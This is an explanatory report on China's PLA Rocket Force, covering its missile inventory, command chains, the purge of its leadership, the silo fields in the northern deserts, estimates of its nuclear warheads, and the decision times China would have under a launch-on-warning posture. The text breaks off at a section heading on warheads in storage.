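# The PLA Rocket Force: Missiles, Nuclear Expansion and the Debate over Automation

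## What does the Rocket Force command, and who commands it?

The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. It is one of the four services of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), alongside the army, navy and air force. Its weapons range from short-range missiles that can reach Taiwan to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that can reach the United States. Most carry conventional explosives, but the nuclear ones account for the bulk of China's nuclear stockpile, which *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 620 warheads. The navy's submarines and some air force bombers also carry ballistic missiles, so China Daily, a state newspaper, overstates the force's role when it says the force operates all of the nation's ballistic and cruise missiles.

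China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Outside researchers count bases and brigades mostly from satellite images and Chinese military writing, and take missile totals mostly from US intelligence. Lists of purged generals are based on official announcements and absences from meetings. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists check these kinds of sources against each other. They warn that US government statements rarely come with evidence and can lean towards the worst case.

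### From artillery corps to service

China founded the force on 1 July 1966, less than two years after its first nuclear test, and called it the Second Artillery Corps. Mao Zedong approved it and Premier Zhou Enlai chose the name. That account comes from an anniversary article by the Rocket Force's own Communist Party committee, reproduced in 凤凰网's *火箭军党委发表署名文章* (2026). The corps stayed out of public view for its first two decades, and the public first saw its strategic missiles when nine of them, of three types, appeared in the 1984 National Day parade.

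On 31 December 2015 Xi Jinping renamed the corps the Rocket Force and handed it a flag. In the PLA Daily report *战略导弹部队加快作战力量体系建设 新型大国长剑宣示使命必达*, 魏 and 李 (2026) describe the change as a step from 兵 (a branch of the armed forces) to 军 (a service in its own right). The upgrade, part of a wider reorganization of the PLA, gave the missile troops equal standing with the army, navy and air force. Under its guiding formula, the service is meant to be both nuclear and conventional, and to deter and fight in every domain. The Party still kept its hold on the weapons after the upgrade, and the Party committee's article describes the force as one that the Party's central leadership directly controls and uses.

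### The nuclear terms

China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", a policy known as no first use. To retaliate under this policy, China needs a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an enemy's first attack and strike back. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability because they target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. US targeting has typically concentrated on nuclear and other military targets. China's older response was to spread launchers through tunnels in the mountains, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some of those missiles from being launched.

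Dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, make China's no-first-use promise harder to rely on. Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. An enemy that cannot tell which Chinese missiles are nuclear might make such an attack by mistake. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably also consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival. Kristensen and colleagues, however, find little evidence that the government has departed from the declared policy.

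### Bases, brigades and two kinds of order

The Rocket Force runs nine numbered bases from its headquarters in Beijing. A "base" is a large command spread over several provinces, closer to an army corps than to a single site. Bases 61 to 66 operate missiles. Each controls six to eight brigades, and a brigade normally operates one type of missile. Base 67 looks after the central warhead stockpile and Base 68 maintains infrastructure, while outside analysts assume that Base 69 handles training and missile tests.

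Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades with ballistic or cruise missile launchers. About 34 of these have, or will soon have, launchers that can fire nuclear missiles. That figure overstates the force's nuclear role because it includes every brigade with the dual-capable DF-26, and most DF-26s probably have conventional missions. They attribute most of the recent growth in brigades to conventional missiles.

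Nuclear orders come from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. China's report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty describes nuclear command as highly centralized, with the commission ordering both a higher state of alert and the counterstrike. In that description, the commanders of the Rocket Force and its bases only carry out the order.

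The chain of command for conventional missiles is less clear. China divides its joint forces among five theatre commands, regional headquarters that plan and run operations across the services. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, the Eastern Theatre Command held a joint exercise around Taiwan, and the Rocket Force fired conventional missiles into the sea east of the island. The anniversary account in 人民网's *书写大国长剑新荣光* (2026) credits the theatre command with the exercise and the Rocket Force with organizing the firing. This fits an arrangement in which theatre commanders direct conventional missile fire and the commission keeps the nuclear decision, but it does not establish who would hold launch authority in a war. If the two chains are separate, a brigade with both nuclear and conventional warheads would have to answer to both.

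### The conventional missiles

By number, this is mainly a regional strike force. In April 2026 Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, gave Congress a count of 3,450 missiles, which The Washington Times (2026) broke down by class:

| Class | Range | Missiles | Change during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | under 1,000 km | 900 | none |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000–3,000 km | 1,300 | none |
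| Intermediate-range ballistic (DF-26) | 3,000–5,500 km | 550 | up 50 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | over 5,500 km | 400 | none |
| Ground-launched cruise | varies | 300 | down 100 |

Nearly nine in ten of these missiles are for use inside Asia and the western Pacific. The newspaper's component figures add up to 50 fewer missiles than a year earlier, although it presented the total as an expansion. Only the number of DF-26 missiles increased.

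Most of the short-range missiles are based within range of Taiwan. The medium-range missiles can reach bases and ports around the region, and the best-known recent one is the DF-17. It carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Defenders therefore cannot simply extrapolate its path, as they would for an ordinary ballistic warhead. In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-17 might also carry nuclear warheads. Its later reports omit this and describe the missile as conventional, and Kristensen and colleagues leave it out of their nuclear count.

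Cruise missiles fly within the atmosphere under engine power, and PLA Daily presents them as precision weapons. The DF-26 ballistic missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It can hit land targets as far away as Guam, the main US base in the western Pacific, and ships at sea, including aircraft carriers. A newer missile, the DF-27, may have a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists it among conventional weapons for striking land targets and ships, although Kristensen and colleagues classify it as dual-capable and call the reporting on it highly unclear. A conventional missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres would count as an ICBM, a class that China has so far reserved for nuclear warheads.

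### Why the DF-26 is hard to read

China had 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018, by Pentagon estimates. It now has about 300, with 550 missiles, so many launchers could fire a second time. The launchers are divided among eight brigades, and two more brigades may be under construction. Construction since 2023 has given one of the eight, the 611 Brigade in Anhui province, a layout unlike any other known Rocket Force base. Xi visited it in October 2024.

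Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for its DF-26 force, fewer than one for every five missiles. An observer watching DF-26 launchers leave their garrison can therefore guess that most are conventional, but cannot tell which from the trucks. Some earlier analysts described a "fast switch" design in which crews could change the warhead even after loading the missile onto its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues doubt this because a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and trained people, which probably ties it to particular units. The Pentagon also lists three variants of the missile, and in September 2025 China paraded one marked DF-26D. If the letters follow the pattern of the older DF-21, the DF-26D is a conventional anti-ship version.

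Separate nuclear and conventional variants would help an enemy only if it could tell them apart in the field and China kept them in separate units. China may not, since the 646 Brigade at Korla, in Xinjiang, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. It is the first brigade that analysts have confirmed to have both.

Mixing nuclear and conventional roles on the DF-26 could lead to escalation in two ways. In the case Kristensen and colleagues describe, China might prepare or launch a conventional DF-26 against a US base, and the United States might mistake it for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or strike first. The other case begins with an American attack. In a war over Taiwan, US commanders would have strong reasons to destroy DF-26 launchers, which threaten Guam and US carriers, and some of the launchers they hit might be nuclear. China would then have to decide whether the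 attack was an ordinary conventional strike or the start of a counterforce campaign, which is the situation covered by the private caveat to no first use. China is not unusual in taking this risk, since Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea also mix the two roles on missiles of this kind, but it has built a great many of them.

A low-yield warhead would make the problem worse, because it would suit the same precise targets as the conventional version. The Washington Times treats such a warhead as settled fact, but the Pentagon, as quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, says only that the DF-26 "would be well suited" to one.

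### The purge

In July 2023 the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, had been missing from public view for weeks. The South China Morning Post reported that military investigators were looking into Li along with current and former deputies. On 31 July state media announced a new commander, and, as AFP's *China replaces nuclear arsenal Rocket Force leadership* (2023) noted, gave no reason for Li's removal. The political commissar went too. (Every large PLA unit has a commissar, a Party officer of roughly equal rank who works beside the commander and answers for loyalty.)

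Neither replacement had made a career in missiles, which suggests that Xi did not trust the service to supply its own leaders. Wang Houbin, the new commander, had been deputy commander of the navy, and Xu Xisheng, the new commissar, came from the air force. According to China Daily, Zhang Youxia read out the order at their promotion ceremony and He Weidong presided. Both were vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, and Xi has since purged them.

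China next removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023. Kristensen and colleagues note that Li would have been responsible for approving purchases of nuclear weapons. By then, investigators had also targeted executives in the missile industry, and in 2024 they turned to the nuclear and shipbuilding industries. The Party expelled Li Shangfu and Li Yuchao in July 2024.

Wang Houbin served as commander for a little over two years. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled him and eight other senior officers. In *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) conclude that the campaign has hit the Rocket Force harder than any other service, by a wide margin. Beijing has officially purged all four of the force's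 past commanders, including the first, Wei Fenghe, who later became defence minister. Across the PLA, their database lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and 65 more who have gone missing or may be under investigation. The second figure is less certain because it is inferred from absences from meetings.

The removals continued through 2026. In February the national legislature removed nine officers from its list of delegates, including, according to Firstpost, Major General Yang Guang of the Rocket Force. Yang appears not to have been Wang's successor as head of the service, since The Diplomat places Yang with commanders of operational units, and a major general is two ranks below the one Wang held. On 28 August Beijing formally removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, from the state Central Military Commission, leaving two active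 members of a body that once had seven, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whom AFP's *China promotes Rocket Force general after graft purge* (2025) describes as a Rocket Force general. Zhang Shengmin did not rise through operational command, however, and Lin and colleagues point out that the commission now has no officer who did.

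It is uncertain who commands the Rocket Force at the end of 2026. Newly promoted generals had taken over several key commands by August, but CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. In November, observers had to identify even the new theatre command chiefs from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Xi is clearly at the top of the nuclear chain of command, but it is unclear who fills the level just below, where a service commander would turn an order from the commission into instructions for the bases.

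### Money, loyalty or faction

The official charges are mostly about money and discipline. Those against Wang were serious violations of Party discipline and financial crimes involving very large sums. The language about Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli was more political. PLA Daily accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman of the commission.

The purge of the Rocket Force was partly a response to real corruption. Lin and colleagues trace much of it to an investigation of corrupt procurement dating back to the service's creation in 2015, a period when it was rapidly buying missiles and building silos. They add that the service draws extra scrutiny because it controls nuclear missiles. But they do not think corruption explains the whole campaign, and they list poor performance, personal patronage networks and factional struggles as other likely causes.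 There has also been talk of leaked secrets, though the charges against Wang do not include leaking secrets.

Corruption alone does not easily explain Wang's fall. Xi brought him in from the navy to take over a service with a rotten procurement system, and then he fell too. Erickson and Sharman (2025), in *Replacement Removed*, note that Wang had ties to Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the commission's political department until Xi purged Miao as well, and they raise rivalry between the services as another possible explanation. These accounts can all be true. Where promotion depends on patrons, an officer may both pay for a post and owe loyalty for it, and an investigator who traces the money will end up at the patron. The Rocket Force's own Party committee came close to admitting this in June 2026, when it said its clean-up had to go deeper in the use of power and the selection of officers.

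### How much damage

In early 2024, news outlets reported a US intelligence assessment that corruption had eroded confidence in the PLA, especially in the Rocket Force. Its examples included faulty silo lids. In *Peace Disease*, another CSIS study, published in November 2026, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argued that losing so many operational commanders would probably make the PLA less effective in combat. They also doubt that Xi is replacing the purged officers with better fighters, and suspect that loyalty may matter more.

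The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's think tank on China, took a calmer view in May 2026. In a report quoted by The Washington Times (2026), it accepted that the purge may have disrupted procurement and could delay some advanced systems. But it judged that the Rocket Force's "long-term trajectory remains upward", because the defence budget keeps growing and the leadership remains committed to modernization.

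Neither study took a neutral sample of the evidence. Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses because other research dwells on Chinese strengths, while the Air Force institute was surveying the growth of Chinese air, space and missile power. The hardware mostly supports the institute's account. China added 50 DF-26s in 2025, during the purge, and sites connected with missile production and the Rocket Force have grown by about 21 million square feet since 2020, according to a CNN investigation cited by Kristensen and colleagues. The purge may also have helped the force, since the Pentagon thinks the corruption inquiry probably led it to repair its silos. But missiles delivered in 2025 may have come from contracts and factories that predate the worst of the arrests, so a delay in newer systems might not show up for some years.

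Hardware also reveals little about command. The best evidence on command comes from Lin and colleagues and concerns other parts of the PLA. In 2024 China launched each of two large exercises around Taiwan within four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025, with the Eastern Theatre Command missing several leaders, the delays were 19 and 12 days. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, but routine operations continued much as before. If the same pattern holds in the Rocket Force, its brigades can keep drilling and receiving missiles under acting commanders, and the weakness would appear in large, fast and unrehearsed operations. Lin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interim leaders could handle an accident or a crisis.

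Kristensen and colleagues think the purge makes Xi unlikely to hand nuclear warheads over to the military under normal circumstances.

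## Why has China built hundreds of missile silos, and what is in them?

For about forty years, China kept only a small number of its ICBMs in silos, which are underground launch shafts with heavy lids. In March 2020 it began building 320 more silos in three northern deserts, and it is adding another 30 in the mountains of central and eastern China. Kristensen and colleagues consider this construction, together with new bases for truck-mounted ICBMs, the largest expansion of China's nuclear arsenal ever. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs.

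Researchers outside government, including the team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), revealed the desert silo fields in 2021. China had not announced them, and most public knowledge of their layout comes from commercial satellite images.

| Field | Location | Silos | Area | Underground works found nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Gansu | 120 | 1,110 km² | one, unfinished in March 2026 |
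| Hami | eastern Xinjiang | 110 | 1,030 km² | two, finished in 2022 and 2023 |
| Yulin | Inner Mongolia | 90 | 830 km² | none |

The silos in all three fields stand about three kilometres apart, too far for an attacker to count on destroying two with one warhead. Yumen and Hami are laid out in almost perfect triangular grids, each inside a single perimeter. Yulin has a looser pattern, with a separate fence around each silo. The Pentagon lists each field as one brigade, although a Chinese ICBM brigade normally has only six to 12 launchers. Some analysts expect the fields to become whole new bases.

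The desert silos are for solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch quickly. The 30 mountain silos are for the DF-5, an older and larger liquid-fuelled ICBM, and will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. One version of the DF-5 can carry up to five warheads. If all 30 silos held that version, they could launch up to 150 warheads, nearly half as many as the 320 desert silos could with one warhead each. Some may instead get the newer DF-5C, which has a single warhead of several megatons.

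### What a silo field costs an attacker

An attacker would normally aim two warheads at each silo, in case one fails or misses. Destroying the 320 desert silos would therefore take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. Including the new DF-5 silos would raise the total to 700. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* assumes that the United States would have to hold half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. A strike on the new silos would use 700 of the remaining 900 or so, leaving about 200 for China's older silos, mobile launchers, submarine bases and command posts.

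An attacker who cannot tell empty silos from full ones has to target them all. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* raised the possibility of a "shell game", in which China leaves some silos empty or puts dummy missiles in them. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda noted that this could also serve as a stopgap while China built enough missiles to fill every silo. The silo fields are also beyond the range of US conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons.

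Silos are vulnerable because they cannot move. If researchers can find them in commercial images, US planners can target them. CSIS modeled a US strike with submarine-launched warheads, adapting a 2020 study by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. No silos survived against today's force. Even with the fields full in 2035, no more than two or three silo-based ICBMs survived. These results depend on published estimates of how accurate US warheads are and how much blast a silo can take, and China has not disclosed the strength of its silos. Even so, the missiles inside would probably be lost unless China launched them before the attack landed.

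CSIS nevertheless concludes that such a strike would use up too many US warheads. So the silos may protect the force as a whole while doing little for the missiles inside them, since every warhead aimed at a silo cannot be used against a mobile launcher. Mobile launchers are vulnerable too. In the same model, a US strike in the 2030s left at most 22 of them, with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China had dispersed them on high alert. Israel claims to have destroyed a third of Iran's missile launchers in its 2025 campaign, which gives Chinese planners a recent reason not to rely on mobile launchers alone.

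The United States could change this calculation by deploying more warheads. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian deployed forces, has expired, as Choi (2026) notes in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. An analyst whose work is described in Asia Times argues against deploying more warheads and recommends that Washington accept mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can escape retaliation.

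China has also been building around the silos. In May 2026 the Reuters investigation *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), found more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries could use, along with bunkers and communications sites. The construction covers thousands of square kilometres of desert beyond the silo fields and includes two octagonal installations in Xinjiang. Three analysts who examined the images for Reuters thought some of the facilities might serve electronic warfare, satellite communications or command, but these are guesses based on the buildings' shapes. If the pads are for air defence and mobile missiles, an attacker would face more targets and might need more than two warheads per silo.

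### Are there missiles inside?

The missile meant for the desert silos is probably a version of the DF-31, a solid-fuelled ICBM that China also deploys on trucks. At a Beijing parade in September 2025, China showed a vehicle carrying a canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for 井 (*jing*, "well"), the PLA's word for a silo. The Pentagon refers only to "DF-31 class" missiles. Kristensen and colleagues assume each missile carries one warhead.

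The number of loaded silos is harder to establish. In its annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon said that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the desert silos. A year earlier it had said only that some were loaded. FAS has searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

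The lack of images showing missiles being loaded is only weak evidence against the Pentagon's claim. Commercial satellites do not photograph a site continuously, so crews could load a silo between passes. But they would have had to do so unnoticed more than a hundred times, and the Pentagon has published no evidence that outsiders could check.

Even the Pentagon's figures imply that many silos are empty. The Pentagon credits China with 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers have no missile. Its missile count did not rise in 2025. Construction continues at all three silo fields, and Kristensen and colleagues think full operation may be some years away.

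Some finished silos may not have worked. The US intelligence assessment of early 2024 reportedly found that faulty lids would keep missiles from launching effectively. Between April and May that year, FAS saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them, but they could have sheltered shafts left open to the desert weather for long periods during lid repairs. The images cannot show what was wrong, but their timing fits the intelligence claim. In December 2025, the Pentagon repeated that lids had malfunctioned.

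*Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China launched several silo-based ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, a test the Pentagon disclosed a year later. The launches do not show whether the silo lids at Yumen now work.

A missile in a silo may also have no warhead on it. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, many of them in a central facility in the Qinling mountains. Brigade crews at the desert silo fields would probably fit the warheads to the missiles on site. The tunnels at Yumen and Hami could hold warheads for that purpose, since desert heat, dust and floods would make climate-controlled storage necessary. Only the Chinese government, and perhaps the US government, knows whether warheads are kept there.

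### Counting the warheads

The FAS estimate of about 620 warheads depends partly on the silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 460 warheads without the new silos, and can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 to them. They include these warheads because they assume China has produced warheads for missiles it is still fielding.

The figure of 620 is therefore an attempt to reconcile the Pentagon's number with visible forces and should not count as independent confirmation. Choi reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, but Kristensen and Korda have long helped prepare SIPRI's nuclear estimates.

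The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620 in 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 290 in 2019, which implies average growth of only 47 a year since then. The Pentagon's own estimates rose faster, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, or about 100 a year. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon simply extended that earlier growth rate to 2030. The Pentagon has kept the projection even though its latest report describes production as slowing.

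Filling the desert silos would not be enough to bring China to 1,000 warheads. Putting one warhead in each would add roughly half of the 380 extra warheads needed, raising China's ICBM warheads from just over 400 to about 600. The rest would have to go on missiles that carry several warheads, on submarines and bombers, or on regional missiles such as the DF-26.

US agencies have overestimated China's nuclear arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Projections since 2021 have been more accurate. That year the Pentagon forecast 700 deliverable warheads by 2027, and a stockpile of 620 in 2026 is roughly in line with that. Korda calls 1,000 by 2030 "increasingly plausible". The Pentagon's 2022 report also projected 1,500 by 2035, but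 later reports have not repeated that projection.

Plutonium becomes a serious limit on China's arsenal only as the arsenal grows. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues judge this enough for perhaps 1,000 warheads, or just under 3 kilograms of plutonium each. China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, so it would need to produce more for a much larger arsenal.

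The most likely source of new plutonium is a pair of CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province. Both are fast breeders, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. By some estimates they could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads at roughly 3 kilograms each. Recent images suggest that one reactor may be running, but the Pentagon's 2025 report described the other as still under construction. China says both are civilian, and some experts consider fast breeders a very inefficient way to make weapons material. China's civilian claim has been harder to check since it stopped reporting its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017. Zhang thinks fissile material limits China's buildup less than many analysts assume.

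### Survival, status or coercion

Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, explains the buildup as a response to a change in China's main adversary. In this account, China has always sized its nuclear force against the country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped expanding its force once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.

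Zhang argues that Chinese leaders worried most about the combination of counterforce and missile defence. A US first strike would destroy most of China's missiles, and interceptors would then have to stop only the few that remained. The retaliatory strike in the CSIS model, fewer than 30 warheads, is small enough that advocates of stronger US missile defences think future systems should be able to stop it. If China started with more missiles, more would survive for the defences to handle.

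Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that such calculations drove the decision. In *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he points out that China did not greatly expand its arsenal when Ronald Reagan launched a missile-defence programme in 1983, or when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. The US has improved its defences only gradually since then, while China began building three silo fields at nearly the same time. If missile defence were the main worry, manoeuvring missiles or better decoys would have been cheaper than silos. Shortly before the fields were discovered, senior Chinese experts were also arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible.

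Zhao thinks Xi wants a larger arsenal for political reasons, to persuade the United States to accept China's political system and treat China as a power it must coexist with. Both fear and ambition motivate Xi, and his support for the programme has shielded the military from outside experts who might have questioned it.

Zhang's history answers part of this. China had less reason to react in 1983, when its main adversary was the Soviet Union. Its lack of reaction in the years after 2002 is harder to explain, unless its main adversary changed only in 2011. Zhao also accepts half of Zhang's case, that large numbers of silos can help against a disarming first strike. Both trace the expansion to Xi's judgement of the United States, but they differ over what might slow it. Zhang argues that its final size will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds.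 If Zhao is right, restraint on those weapons would achieve little unless the political relationship also improved.

Some US officials see a more aggressive purpose and have said that China seeks to match or even surpass the United States. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that a larger arsenal could give Beijing new options for nuclear coercion, including during military provocations against US allies. The claim about numerical parity is weak, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the US stockpile. Coercion is harder to rule out, because China would not need parity for it. A force that could reliably retaliate might make Washington more hesitant to defend Taiwan, whatever Beijing's reason for building it. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that the same force could make Chinese leaders less afraid of losing their weapons and therefore less likely to overreact in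 a crisis. They expect that China had several motives, including prestige.

In a white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025, Beijing said that China keeps its arsenal to the minimum its security requires and will never join a nuclear arms race. It has never defined that minimum. Beijing also accused Washington of blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence, and listed survivability and the ability to penetrate defences among the capabilities it is improving. The accusation weakens another of Zhao's arguments, that Beijing would have blamed US weapons openly if they were the real cause. It now does so, although it still has not acknowledged the buildup or linked it to the silos.

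### What Beijing has disclosed

When researchers found the silo fields in 2021, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills and the government declined to comment. Chinese official sources then barely mentioned the fields for five years. In June 2026, a PLA Daily article by 魏 and 李 described ICBM troops standing guard "beneath the rock", but the only silo it mentioned was the force's first, hidden deep in the mountains.

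A fuller disclosure came at the end of July, when Cui Daohu, a 30-year veteran of a Rocket Force engineering brigade, described the brigade's work in a documentary on the state broadcaster CCTV. Cui said that each finished position meant China could deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready sooner. *Cartas de triunfo estratégicas* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet RT en Español summarized reporting by the South China Morning Post, presented this as China admitting that it had built new nuclear silos.

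The Chinese wording is vaguer. On 30 July the state-run site Huanqiu published a text about Cui, *托举大国长剑* (2026), which refers to "underground strategic positions" (地下战略阵地), a term that could also cover tunnels. It describes the precise work of fitting heavy components, in which a single scratch could shorten the equipment's life, but does not use a word for silo or give any number, place or missile type. CCTV's summary of the series' Rocket Force episode, *制胜丨第五集《东风浩荡》* (2026), calls the missiles a cornerstone of national security and does not mention silo construction either.

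RT en Español inferred from Cui's description that the positions were for the DF-5. If that is right, Cui was talking about the mountain silos, not the three desert fields.

The story resurfaced as bigger news on 17 September. *Šta se dešava, Kina potvrdila masovnu izgradnju silosa za nuklearne projektile* (2026), in the Bosnian daily Oslobođenje, reported that China had confirmed mass silo construction, and listed the three desert fields with their 320 silos. The same day, *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, called it the first public comment on the project by a source tied to the Chinese state. That source was most likely the July documentary again, since Jutarnji list tagged its article with Cui's name. The figures for the desert fields match those FAS had already drawn from satellite images.

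## Could China launch its missiles before an attack lands?

The missiles in China's new silos would probably survive a US attack only if crews fired them before it landed. China has traditionally planned to ride out an attack and then retaliate with whatever is left. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect the incoming missiles but before they explode. Chinese military writers use the term early warning counterstrike (预警反击), which the Pentagon treats as much the same thing.

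A country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing an attack needs missiles that survive it, but does not need to launch them quickly. *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Zhao, 2015) described a common belief that China would wait days, or even a week, before retaliating. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) points out that warning systems had no role in such a plan, because a few minutes' notice would not have changed the response.

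Those few minutes matter a great deal for silos. CSIS argues that China would need a stronger warning network and the ability to launch under attack to make its silos useful for a second strike. Launch under attack is the US government's name for its own posture. It differs technically from launch on warning, but both leave leaders little time to decide. If China could launch under attack reliably, a US president could no longer expect to destroy the missiles before they launched. But Chinese leaders would have to decide on nuclear war within minutes, based on sensor data that might be wrong.

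### From rocket plume to launch order

Infrared satellites can detect a rising missile's hot exhaust plume against the cold Earth. China's warning satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, where each one keeps roughly the same part of the globe in view. Gorgoń places them over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. China calls them communications test satellites and has published little about them, but outside analysts link them to a warning programme called Huoyan, or "fire eyes".

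The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives the best public figures on how quickly China's early-warning satellites work. The satellites can "reportedly" detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

Satellites can no longer see a missile's plume once its engines burn out, so large radars have to pick it up later in its flight. Gorgoń reports at least seven of these radars at six sites, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres according to Chinese sources. Tracking the missile helps staff judge where it will land, and the Department of Defense thinks the radars can probably corroborate the satellites' alert. Korda infers that China is building a system like the American and Russian ones, in which two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack,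 although other analysts doubt that China requires this.

Staff at the command centre then have to judge whether the attack is real, how big it is and what it is aimed at. Until April 2024 the Strategic Support Force, which handled space and cyber operations, ran the radars. China then dissolved it and put its space arm directly under the Central Military Commission. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) writes that this probably gives the commission closer oversight of early warning. The commission would decide whether to retaliate, and its order would go down to the crews who fire the missiles.

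### How many minutes are left

Zhao puts an ICBM's flight time from the United States to China at 20 to 30 minutes. A submarine can fire from much closer, but Zhao gives no flight time for its missiles, so the 15 minutes in the table below is an assumption. The table uses four minutes, the slower of the Pentagon's reporting times, for every missile.

China has not published how long it needs to send an order and launch, so the table uses two values. Five minutes is an assumption for well-drilled crews. Eleven minutes is inferred from Zhao's estimate that leaders would have "about 15 minutes at most" to decide. If that refers to a 30-minute flight, everything else takes 15 minutes. The alert accounts for four of them, which leaves 11 to send the order and launch.

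| Incoming missile | Flight time | Left after the alert | Left to decide, if launch takes 5 min (assumed) | Left to decide, if launch takes 11 min (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, longer flight | 30 min | 26 min | 21 min | 15 min |
| ICBM, shorter flight | 20 min | 16 min | 11 min | 5 min |
| Submarine missile | 15 min (assumed) | 11 min | 6 min | none |

The bottom row matters most for the silos because the US strike that CSIS modelled used submarine-launched warheads. If the Pentagon's three to four minutes are counted from detection rather than launch, each decision time is up to 90 seconds shorter.

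The top row also overstates the decision time if leaders want radar confirmation. An ICBM that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes averages about 330 kilometres a minute, so a radar near the target with a range of 4,000 kilometres could not detect it until about 12 minutes before impact. That leaves seven minutes to decide if the launch takes five minutes, and one if it takes 11. Radars closer to the border along the missile's path would detect it somewhat earlier. A coastal radar might track a missile fired from the western Pacific for most of its flight, so waiting for confirmation would take less time, but leaders would have little time to begin with.

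These rough calculations are close to the estimate of Hans Kristensen, the FAS count's lead author. Cheng quotes him as expecting only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact". In that time, staff would have to reach Xi, explain what the sensors had detected and get an answer.

### Warheads in storage

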